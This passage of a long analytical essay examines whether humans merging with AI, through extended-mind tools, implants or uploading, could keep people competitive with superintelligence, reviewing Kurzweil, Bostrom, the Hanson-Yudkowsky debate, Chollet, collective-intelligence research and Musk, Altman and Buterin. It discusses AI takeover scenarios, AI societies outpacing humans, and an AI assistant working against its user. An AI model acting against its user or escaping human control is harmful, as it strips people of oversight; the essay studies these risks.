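They considered the fourth debatable, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. By these standards, they thought the Internet would probably not count as part of most people's minds, though some files on a person's own computer might.

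Many philosophers disagree. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool does not become part of thinking merely by being closely connected to it. They also argue that ink marks mean something only because people read them that way, while thoughts have meanings of their own, much as Harnad distinguished a machine's symbols from its users' interpretations. Brie Gertler instead denies that stored beliefs belong to the mind at all. On her view, Otto's entry is outside his mind, and Inga's memory of the address is also outside hers until she thinks of it. Clark and Chalmers had foreseen that answer and called it extreme, though perhaps the most consistent way to reject their conclusion.

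If Clark and Chalmers are right, merging with a machine does not require surgery. An AI assistant that someone always carries, consults and trusts could become part of that person's mind, at least when it stores what the person has told it. The case is weaker for new answers from the assistant, because the user has never endorsed them. Clark and Chalmers add that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, switching off such an assistant could injure its user.

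The assistant's goals may still differ from the user's. Otto's notebook has no plans of its own, but Clark and Chalmers extend their argument to other people, who do. Their examples include a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals. He may hold some of the customer's beliefs and still act against the customer's interests, for example by overcharging. An AI system could likewise hold much of what a person knows and work against that person, and automatic trust would make this easier. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake and goes there. Anyone who secretly altered the entry could send him to the wrong street just as easily.

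### Nanobots and the order of events

The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a much closer connection in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to travel through the capillaries into the brain, exchange signals with its neurons and link them to outside computers. A person's biological intelligence would stay about the same, while the machine part would grow exponentially and come to do most of the thinking. He predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in that year alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

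Kurzweil has kept both dates. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he said that by 2029, and probably sooner, AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to be mistaken for a person. He said of 2045, "I'm sticking with that prediction." According to a review in Business Standard, his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, predicts that nanobots will connect the outer layer of the brain to the cloud in the 2030s. In *We Are the Borg*, the science writer Sam Kean accepts that many of Kurzweil's predictions could come true someday but thinks his insistence that the Singularity is close undermines the book.

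For the second species argument, the order of events matters more than the exact years. According to Penguin's summary of *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s and people will connect their brains directly to it by 2045. Superintelligent AI might then exist for several years, perhaps more than a decade, before most people could merge with it. Early nanobots would shorten this gap, but something other than merging would have to keep people safe during it.

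Merger might not keep people in the lead for long either. The survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) includes an objection from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. He argues that if a computer can have far more processing power than a brain, the biological part of a combined mind will be insignificant, and the whole will hardly differ from a pure AI. The survey also reports that Kurzweil made the same argument himself and said that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades". Sotala and Yampolskiy think the outcome depends on the design. An extension that worked like the rest of the brain and grew into it gradually might leave someone's values roughly intact, while a connection to very different software could change them.

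### Surgery, eyes and the limits of the brain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that brain interfaces would get people to superintelligence. His first objection, in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), is the risk of surgery. Electrodes in the brain can cause infection and bleeding, shift out of place and damage mental abilities. Implants that send a current deep into the brain help some people with Parkinson's disease move far more freely, but in one study Bostrom cites, patients with such implants did worse than others on verbal fluency and memory. A severely disabled person may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return. Engineering is most likely to overcome this objection, and Kurzweil's nanobots, if anyone could build them, would not require opening the skull.

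Bostrom's next objection, that healthy people already have good connections to computers, would apply even if surgery were perfectly safe. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second, about ten times what Vinge hoped to get from a plug in the optic nerve, and the visual part of the brain is already adapted to interpreting them. For output, an implant that picked up silent speech would do roughly the same job as a microphone and speech recognition software. A device outside the body is also easier to replace. The argument is weaker for output than for input, because speaking and typing convey information much more slowly than sight does, and a faster output channel might be valuable if the brain has more to send.

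Bostrom's deepest objection is that sending more data into the brain would not make anyone think or learn much faster unless engineers also improved the parts that make sense of it, which are nearly the whole brain. At the limit, they would have to build a replacement for the brain, which amounts to building AGI. That AGI could just as well sit in a metal box as in a skull. This kind of enhancement therefore requires first building the technology it was supposed to help people keep up with.

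He also considers the hope that a brain would gradually learn to use an implant, as an infant learns to use its eyes. He replies that if a brain can learn to read an unfamiliar stream of signals, engineers could show it the same pattern on a screen, without surgery. Sending whole thoughts from one brain to another is also difficult because each brain develops its own way of representing complex ideas, so there is no common format to copy.

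Together these objections make a strong case that implants would add little to what a healthy person can do with a good screen. However, using a screen does not overcome the brain's slowness either.

### Merger as a safety measure

Sotala and Yampolskiy, who assessed merger as protection against AI, were more favourable to it. They wrote that gains in AI's abilities would not, in principle, be a problem if people could improve themselves to the same level. They named merging with machines among the most promising options for the medium term, along with regulating research, building AI that only answers questions, confining AI systems, and giving them weaknesses in their motivation. For the long term they preferred AI that learns human values or has a human-like design.

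However, they mainly support uploading, which they found the most promising way to enhance people because software is easier to examine and alter than living tissue. A brain in software could also run very fast. If a research team became the first uploads, its members might do years of work on AI safety while little time passed for everyone else. But such a team would be extremely powerful and would have to be very trustworthy.

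Uploading might come too late, because AI might come first. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares uploading to enlarging a bird until it can carry passengers, instead of learning the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that someone who knows no architecture could copy a sturdy house more easily than design one. Neither comparison shows which technology will come first. An upload would also be a mind that evolved for another environment, and Moravec argued that it could stay competitive with AI only by becoming very unlike a human.

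Competition among the uploads could also change them. The economist Robin Hanson expects employers to copy the workers who are most productive and most willing to be copied, so later generations would mostly be minds that accept deletion as long as another copy survives. Bostrom worries that people might hand over one skill after another to modules without consciousness, until nobody was left to experience anything. An attacker who took over the computer running an upload could replace that person with a copy of someone loyal to the attacker. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded from Moravec's argument that uploading might give other approaches to AI safety more time, but would be only a short-term solution by itself.

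## 2008 to 2026: Does intelligence depend on a society?

The uploads in Robin Hanson's scenario work in an economy full of other workers, and Hanson expects other kinds of advanced AI to do the same. Like several other writers, he thinks human ability comes mostly from societies, through the division of labour and accumulated knowledge, and much less from the individual brain. If the same holds for AI, no single machine could outgrow the society that built it, however well it reasoned, and AI would still need a society even if it could do without a body.

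### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) lists several futures he distrusted, including space colonies and a "local singularity", in which sudden advances let one small group take over everything. In each, some part of the world hardly depends on the rest, whereas people became rich through a worldwide division of labour. In late 2008 Hanson debated the local singularity with Eliezer Yudkowsky on their shared blog. Yudkowsky held that an AI redesigning itself, as I. J. Good had imagined, could overtake everyone else. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson later described this as a "small project machine in a basement" taking over the world in perhaps a weekend. Yudkowsky's 2008 list of his own positions allows for a slower rise, and he thought his argument would still hold if it took two years.

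Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that claims its tools improve one another so fast that it will dominate most industries. Few people would believe it. The nearest real case he could find was Engelbart's team, which built tools to improve human thinking. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

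Yudkowsky answered with arithmetic. Suppose a team makes one of its tools 50 per cent better, but the tool accounts for only 5 per cent of the team's performance. The team improves by 2.5 per cent, which may be too little to help it find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half the performance, the gain is 25 per cent and the team is more likely to keep improving. Engelbart could make copying and pasting easier, but he could not rewrite the parts of the brain that produce good arguments. An AI might rewrite the equivalent parts of itself, and its growth would then resemble compound interest. At an interest rate *m* on a balance of 1, a saver who spends the interest each year has collected *mt* after *t* years. If the saver reinvests it, the balance *y* grows at the rate *dy/dt = my* and reaches *e^(mt)*.

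Yudkowsky also gave an example that supports Hanson's view. If a company creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, making its own research 50 per cent better speeds up the company's progress by only half a per cent. So both men accepted that a system pulls far ahead only if it can do for itself what it would otherwise get from the rest of the world, but they disagreed about whether an AI could do that.

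Hanson concluded from history that innovators gain less of a lead as knowledge spreads more easily. The lineage that first had human brains replaced nearly all its competitors. When farmers spread into Europe, Africa and Bali, however, only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population came from the invaders, because the locals learned to farm. Western Europe started the Industrial Revolution, and by his estimate this raised its relative number of descendants by less than a factor of 2.5. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's economic models assume unmodified human brains, an assumption that would no longer hold with AI.

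They also disagreed about what AI systems could share. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that two AIs that learn separately about an apple will store what they learn in different forms, so passing knowledge between them is hard, and harder if they have different designs. He concluded that improvements would stay with the system that made them. He also doubted that engineers could build an AI that did biology research as well as people but could do nothing else. He compared such an AI to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

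Hanson and Yudkowsky have both been partly right so far. Companies train language models on text from millions of people and buy chips from a worldwide supply chain, and several have released models of similar ability within months of one another. That looks much more like Hanson's economy than a project in a basement. But a single general model now writes programs, translates and answers medical questions, whereas Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built one module that could pass the Turing test. Yudkowsky's toaster comparison still seems apt, but his doubts about sharing look weaker now that engineers routinely train one model on another's answers. None of this rules out a sudden local rise in ability later, when AI systems do more of the research themselves.

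### Chollet's case and the replies to it

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras and later co-founded the ARC Prize, applied the social view to intelligence itself in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). His argument has five main premises:

1. No intelligence is general. Every mind is specialised for certain problems, and the human mind is specialised for being human.
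2. A brain needs a body, an upbringing and a culture to develop. Children who grow up in the wild, without human company, do not acquire human intelligence.
3. Exceptional intelligence does not bring exceptional power. If it did, people with extremely high IQs would solve the world's great problems or take it over.
4. A whole civilisation will create superhuman AI, using books, computers and science that no individual could have produced. One such AI could no more build a better AI alone than one person could.
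5. Systems that improve themselves run into bottlenecks, so their progress is roughly linear, as it is in science.

Yudkowsky answered nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet had supported his first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats random guessing when the results are averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky pointed out that most of those problems have no pattern to find, while the real world is full of patterns. He used coin tosses to illustrate generality in such a world. A program that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 does well with only one kind of coin. A rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace works for coins with any bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it sets the probability of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M*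 + *N* + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it expects heads about two times in three. A person is more general still, because people also notice repeating sequences, such as one head followed by two tails. The theorem therefore fails as an objection, because some minds can be more general than others even if none is completely general.

On upbringing, Yudkowsky replied that human children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that develop without them, but that engineers might still design one. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far better than any person. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without centuries of human knowledge. However, AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go, which let it determine immediately who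 had won, whereas a program cannot find out whether a drug works by playing against itself.

The argument from clever people is weak for a different reason. Human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so the achievements of even John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, show little about what a mind a million times faster could do, just as those of the smartest chimpanzee show little about what humans can do.

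Yudkowsky cited the chess champion Garry Kasparov's win over thousands of people, who chose their moves together online with four chess masters leading them, to show that a crowd can lose to one mind. People do combine their thinking badly, since they have to put everything into words. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players. His win shows that a talented member of a society can beat a badly organised group, but not that he could manage without the society.

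Yudkowsky said that a graph of world economic output refutes linear progress as a general law. He broadly agreed that science had not sped up recently, but blamed human bureaucracies. Boaz Barak disagreed with Chollet more directly in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), saying that science accelerates because it keeps producing better tools for doing science. He added that simulating a large, fast population of merely average humans would speed up discovery. But he thought it unhelpful to treat computer systems as a new species, which he compared to explaining the weather by gods.

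In a later interview for the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet called recursive self-improvement real and said that people can accelerate any problem-solving process. His objection is that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky accepts bottlenecks too. He guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because their experiments would still take time. A 50-fold speedup would still alarm most people, so the existence of bottlenecks settles little until somebody measures how much they slow progress.

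### Kelly's five heresies

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, found five unsupported assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI and answered each with what he called a heresy.

He disputed the assumption that AI is already becoming smarter than people at an exponential rate, arguing that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. This is a good objection to plotting intelligence as a single line, but a rival needs to be ahead only in the abilities that matter to a contest. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the single line, and infers that even the most capable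 AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. It argues that such failures would not show that the AI lacks outstanding general intelligence.

Kelly next argued against general-purpose AI. Engineering involves trade-offs, he wrote, so a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs and excellent at none. Language models have made this argument much less convincing. Specialised programs still beat them at chess and arithmetic, but a general system can be better than most people even if the best specialist beats it at every task.

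Kelly then questioned whether silicon could hold a human mind. In theory, one computer can imitate any other if it has unlimited time and memory, but time matters in practice. He concluded that only tissue like the brain's would think very much as people do, and that making a baby would be cheaper than making such tissue. He expected AI to think differently from people and saw this as its main advantage, so his argument doesn't imply that AI would be less capable.

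Kelly responded to the idea that intelligence can grow without limit by arguing that no other physical quantity is known to be infinite, and that humans might already be close to the maximum. Intelligence may have a limit, but it could be very far above the human level. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a supernova, which is extremely hot but not infinitely so. Kelly also found no sign in 2017 that AI's abilities, as opposed to the resources spent on it, were growing exponentially. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that observation needs to be checked against newer evidence.

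His last heresy matters most for social viability. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief, which he rejects, that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can cure ageing just by reading everything written about cells and thinking hard, because the missing facts have to come from experiments on cells that grow at their own pace. Physicists 1,000 times smarter would still need a particle collider. Yudkowsky had asked why an AI could not solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold largely did so for single proteins, using a method that people had failed to find, but it depended on a large society for the facts, having learned from about 170,000 structures that human laboratories had worked out over decades.

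### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has assembled much of the evidence that human intelligence depends on society. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people flourish because they copy one another's skills and add to them, so a group accumulates methods no member could invent alone. He calls such a group a collective brain. For example, in 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and exhaustion in inland Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless carefully prepared, but had not learned all the steps.

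If skills depend on groups, larger groups should keep more of them. A large group is more likely to include someone who makes a lucky improvement, and the loss of one expert matters less. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) by counting the kinds of tools that ten Pacific island societies used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Contact with other islands also seemed to help. Yap, with 4,791 people and frequent contact, had 43 kinds, while the more isolated Manus, with 13,000 people, had 28. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people and frequent contact, had 19.

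Ten societies are a small sample, and islands differ in more than population. Among hunter-gatherers, Mark Collard and colleagues found that the riskiness of the environment explained toolkits better than population size did. Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn to use image-editing software and teach the next "generation" of learners, for ten generations. Skill rose steadily from one generation to the next when each person could learn from five members of the previous one, but not when each had only one teacher. In the last generation, everyone with five teachers outperformed everyone with one.

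The experiment manipulated the number of teachers, so it supports a causal role for social learning. It does not show that the teachers must be human. The theory requires many learners who vary, copy the best methods and recombine them. Software, unlike people, can make perfect copies of what it has learned, but these copies contribute less variety.

### Language models as part of human culture

In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas bases a general theory of intelligence on the social view. He describes intelligence as an ability to predict and influence the future, including what other minds will do. He argues that complex minds arise when simpler parts cooperate, much as some organisms arose by merging. On this account, AI trained on human language belongs to a collective intelligence that already includes people, so picturing AI as a foreign competitor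 is a mistake.

With James Evans and Benjamin Bratton, he extended the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which predicts that greater intelligence will come from a growing society of people and AI agents, organised through institutions, rather than from one enormous mind. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Junsol Kim and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, provides part of the evidence. It reports that models trained to reason at length write as if several speakers with different views were questioning and correcting one another. Strengthening an internal feature linked to conversational surprise roughly doubled one model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. This is evidence that debate helps reasoning, but the whole debate took place inside one model. If a single system can contain its own society, there is less reason to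 hope that AI will need human company.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, compares language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. In their view, it is misleading to think of a language model as an intelligent agent rather than as something like a library. Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, had earlier worked with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy on tests that involved choosing an object to draw a circle without a compass. Children could see that a round-bottomed teapot would work better than a ruler, though a ruler seems more closely related to a compass. The language models of 2023 were worse at this. Gopnik's explanation is that children find things out by trying them, while models pass on what people have already found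 out.

This is a very good description of a model trained only to predict text. It is less accurate once engineers connect the model to tools and train it on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, because the model can then discover methods that no one wrote down. A cultural origin also doesn't prevent something from acting, since human adults are products of culture too.

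### Could AI form a society of its own?

Even if intelligence is thoroughly social, AIs might meet that requirement without us. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered what would happen if Hanson were right and many AIs improved together by trading discoveries. Biological humans still could not install the improvements, he argued, because nobody can rewrite a brain and its neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. They would be "like a country that no one can invest in". An AI that thought far faster than people would not spend a year of its own time explaining an idea to a person in exchange for a slow and probably wrong answer. This possibility is the most serious problem for the social form of the viability reply, but it depends on AIs being able to organise themselves, which researchers have begun to test.

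In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied how language models come to agree on a name, a form of social order far simpler than an economy. They put between 24 and 200 copies of a model into a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each member of a pair picked a letter from a list as the name, and both scored points if their letters matched. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, did not know that a larger group existed and were not told which letter to agree on, yet the groups settled on a shared one. Groups often favoured particular letters even where single agents showed no preference, and a committed minority could overturn an established choice.

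*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes a more demanding test. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had 16 copies of its model Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent claimed a task by leaving a file in a shared folder, and some specialised in removing duplicate code or in documentation. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in fees, they had written a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile Linux, a large operating system. The division of labour broke down when compiling Linux became a single task, because every agent met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an existing compiler written by people, handle most of the files, so that each agent could work on different errors. The agents did the programming,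 while he designed the tests and reorganised the work when it stalled.

Adding agents can also make results worse. Yubin Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, with the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Teams whose agents worked without checking one another multiplied errors far more than teams with a coordinator.

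Large numbers do not produce a culture by themselves either. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon attracted a very large number of them. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Ming Li and colleagues (2026) found that individual agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with, and that no lasting leaders emerged. Most such agents cannot change their underlying model in response to a conversation, so they lack the learning that made Muthukrishna's groups improve. A reader discussing the 2008 debate under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggested that language models also have little to teach each other because they have mostly read the same text.

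### Learning from their own output

A society of AIs that lasted for many generations would also have to learn from its own work. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. Rare words and facts disappeared early, because the generated text often left them out and the next model never saw them. Errors then built up. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original data in each round.

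Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the usual experiment is unrealistic because it discards the old data at each generation. They showed in a simple statistical model that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation instead adds its output to the existing data, the new data makes up a shrinking share of the total. The contributions to the error then add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value. Experiments with language models and image generators also showed no collapse when data accumulated. However, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that as little as 1 per cent of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. The results are compatible,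 because an error can stay below a limit without shrinking.

Checking the output helps more than keeping old data. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed that selecting the better outputs before training on them can prevent the decline, even when the selection is imperfect. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determine who wins. An AI society could therefore keep learning without people wherever it had a reliable test of its own, as AI already has in much of mathematics and programming. In biology or engineering, the test is usually an experiment, and for now people build and run most laboratories.

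## 2015 to 2023: Merger proposed as a defence against AI, and the first objections

If a society of AIs ran its own laboratories, biological humans would have little to contribute and no obvious way to keep up. Between 2015 and 2023, several technologists, some of them helping to build advanced AI, proposed that people merge with machines before that happened.

People who propose merger as a defence accept most of the second species argument and reject only the claim that AI must remain a separate party. The strongest version of their case adds two claims. The first is that if AI works as part of a person's mind, that person's wishes direct it, so there is no other side to fight. The second is that if merged people control most of the world's AI, they can contain any system that remains separate.

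On this view, a superintelligence cannot displace people who are part of it.

### Musk and the slow thumbs

In 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk said people should not build superintelligent AI at all. When he saw that his warnings had no effect, he helped start OpenAI that December, hoping to develop AI more safely. Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine story *The Merge* says he founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. At a conference that June, he said that he did not love the idea of being an AI's house cat and that the best solution might be "to add an AI layer" to the brain (Teslarati, *Elon Musk reveals details on Neuralink brain-computer with human housecat prevention plan*).

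Musk explained his reasoning most fully to the writer Tim Urban, for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). Someone using a phone communicates by moving two thumbs, which is so slow by a computer's standards that an AI would go ahead without them. The slower the exchange, the more separate the AI remains, and Musk thinks a separate AI is more likely to turn on people. A fast link would let the AI work as a third layer of the brain, on top of the limbic system, which he associates with urges and feelings, and the cortex, which does most of the deliberate thinking. Musk expects people to experience the AI's ideas as their own, just as they say "I'm hungry" without attributing the hunger to their limbic system.

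He wanted billions of people to have this layer and to make decisions about the future together. He said there would be no problem if everyone came from Superman's home planet, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a serious problem.

Musk gives a good reason to think that slow communication makes control difficult, but fast communication would not necessarily secure control. Two firms can exchange data very quickly while trying to ruin each other. Urban also asked about the gap between human and computer thinking speeds, which a better connection would not close. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". MIT Technology Review objected at the time that he had not said how he would get from crude brain recordings to the device Urban described.

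Musk guessed in 2017 that people without disabilities could use such a device in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027. Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed, received his implant in January 2024 and uses it to move a cursor.

Musk has become less hopeful since. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes him as saying, when Neuralink was preparing its first human trials, that a fast interface would give people "the option to go along for the ride" with a benign AI that would otherwise leave them behind. In July 2026, according to a summary of The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and doubted that humans would still be in control in ten. He had told Urban that superintelligence must not get too far ahead of the merged interface, but his present forecast implies that it very likely will.

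### Altman's two outcomes

Sam Altman, another founder of OpenAI, reported in *The Merge* (2017) that most guesses in Silicon Valley were that humans and machines would merge between 2025 and 2075. He believed the merger had already begun, because phones controlled what people did, social media how they felt and search engines what they thought. He wrote that it might later involve electrodes in the brain, or that everyone might just become "really close friends with a chatbot".

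Altman argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about each other. He thought humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

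His examples do not help his case much. The algorithms he describes pursue whatever their makers tell them to, and he admits that he finds them very hard to resist, so the user is closely coupled to them but not in charge. Alex Hudson (2017), who did not think the merge had started, noticed another gap in the essay. It assumes that the machines will want to bring people with them.

Altman returned to the subject in 2025, writing that "the merge happens slowly", as the philosopher Émile Torres recounts in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI became the largest investor in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company Altman co-founded, according to Vittorio Rienzo's *Merge Labs* (2026).

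In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Augmenting people would then be one way of allowing companies to build more capable AI. Constantin adds that the post does not specify the initial limit, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to a laboratory that exceeded it.

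Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and Brockman also strongly disagreed with the idea of gradually handing control to AI. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay, in which the merge is so gradual that people barely notice it and probably cannot stop it.

### Buterin's case

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, came to support merger by ruling out two other plans in *My techno-optimism* (2023). One was to let a single organisation build superintelligent AI for everyone. In nine small Twitter polls, he had asked whether people would prefer a particular body to monopolise AI with a decade's head start or a ten-year delay for everybody. A majority chose the delay every time, and in seven polls by at least two to one. His followers are not a representative sample, but they distrusted companies, governments and international bodies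 alike.

The other plan is to have many AI systems keep one another in check, but Buterin doubts that such a balance would last. Ethereum's developers want no single program to run most of the network, and they needed a coordinated effort to cut the leading program's share from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. An AI that improved itself could pull ahead much faster, and people would then have no force strong enough to restore the balance. Even a stable balance among AI systems might leave humans as pets.

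He therefore prefers tools that extend human thinking. He would start with image editors in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture, rather than the artist typing one request and accepting the result. Brain-computer interfaces would come next and cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually uploading. He thinks keeping a person involved at each step of a decision might also make the AI safer, because people would be less tempted to leave high-level planning to it.

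The early part of this plan is attractive because it works without surgery and gives developers something to build and sell. The later part is less convincing, because a faster link does not speed up the brain, and Buterin expects AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people. He acknowledges that interfaces that can read and write minds are dangerous, and would like open-source developers who care strongly about security to take the lead.

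In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he again doubted that competing AI developers would stay close together. His essay *d/acc: one year later* (2025) added an emergency measure that would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, to give humanity time to prepare.

### Keeping up with the machines

Musk, Altman and Buterin each combine claims that could be true or false independently: that merger would keep humans competitive, that it would give AI human values, and that the people who merged would survive. A merged person might be very competitive but serve the company that made the implant. A perfect digital copy of a woman might share all her values without being her.

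Yudkowsky compared biological humans to a country no one can invest in, and the comparison also applies to merged humans. Engineers could keep redesigning the AI part of a merged mind but not the brain, so the brain would become as insignificant as de Garis predicted. A rival AI would have the same improvements without needing input from a brain.

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in his blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). Like Bostrom, he thinks that an interface alone would add little and that a real merger would mean rewiring the whole brain. He expects that by the time anyone can do this, people will have nothing left to contribute. A few rich eccentrics might merge anyway, but they would still be almost as far behind the AIs as everyone else.

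Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that people have probably made a mistake somewhere if they need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology. He would rather change how engineers design the machines. His objection is a good reason to look for another solution first, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the mistake has already happened. Musk turned to merger because he had given up on persuading people not to build superintelligence.

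Even a merger that worked would create a problem for people who stayed out of it. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, on the policy blog Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that augmentation is probably the only way for people to keep up with AI. He hopes they will be able to refuse it for medical, religious or other personal reasons, but he isn't sure they will, and he doubts that markets alone would protect the choice. If one law firm's partners got implants that let them prepare a case in an afternoon, lawyers elsewhere would have to get implants too or lose their clients. Once they all had them, no firm would have an advantage, and every lawyer would have accepted the risks of surgery.

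Others will want an implant but be unable to afford one. Torres expects the rich to merge and leave everyone else behind, and asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on. Torres bases this prediction largely on how technology billionaires live now, but prices might fall as they did for mobile phones. Buterin points out that AI already divides people according to whether they can use it. But merged people would be the second species to anyone without an implant, and a ten-year wait for affordable implants could matter a great deal if merged people used that time to take over the economy.

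### Whose goals would the merged mind pursue?

Musk's comparison with the brain is the best argument that a merged mind would keep human goals. The cortex can support far more elaborate thought than the limbic system, yet people use much of that thought to get food, comfort and company. So the more intelligent part of a mind can serve the goals of the less intelligent part.

However, the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither outlives it. A company would train the AI layer separately, could change it overnight and could keep running it after the user died. The limbic system isn't always in charge either. People on hunger strike, for example, refuse food despite their hunger.

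If the AI does most of the thinking, it may also end up choosing the goals, without rebelling. Suppose a woman's AI layer considers 1,000 plans for her future and offers her the best three. Choosing one plan from 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while choosing one from three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. By this measure, the AI has done about 84 per cent of the choosing. The measure ignores how much the plans differ, and her choice still matters a lot if she understands the three and can ask for others. If she can't follow the AI's reasons, the standards it used to pick the three matter more than what she wants.

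Those standards might match her values very well if engineers had succeeded in making the AI want what she wants. But getting AI systems to pursue what people intend is the alignment problem, which merger was supposed to make less pressing. Solving it may not be enough. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's post as saying that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

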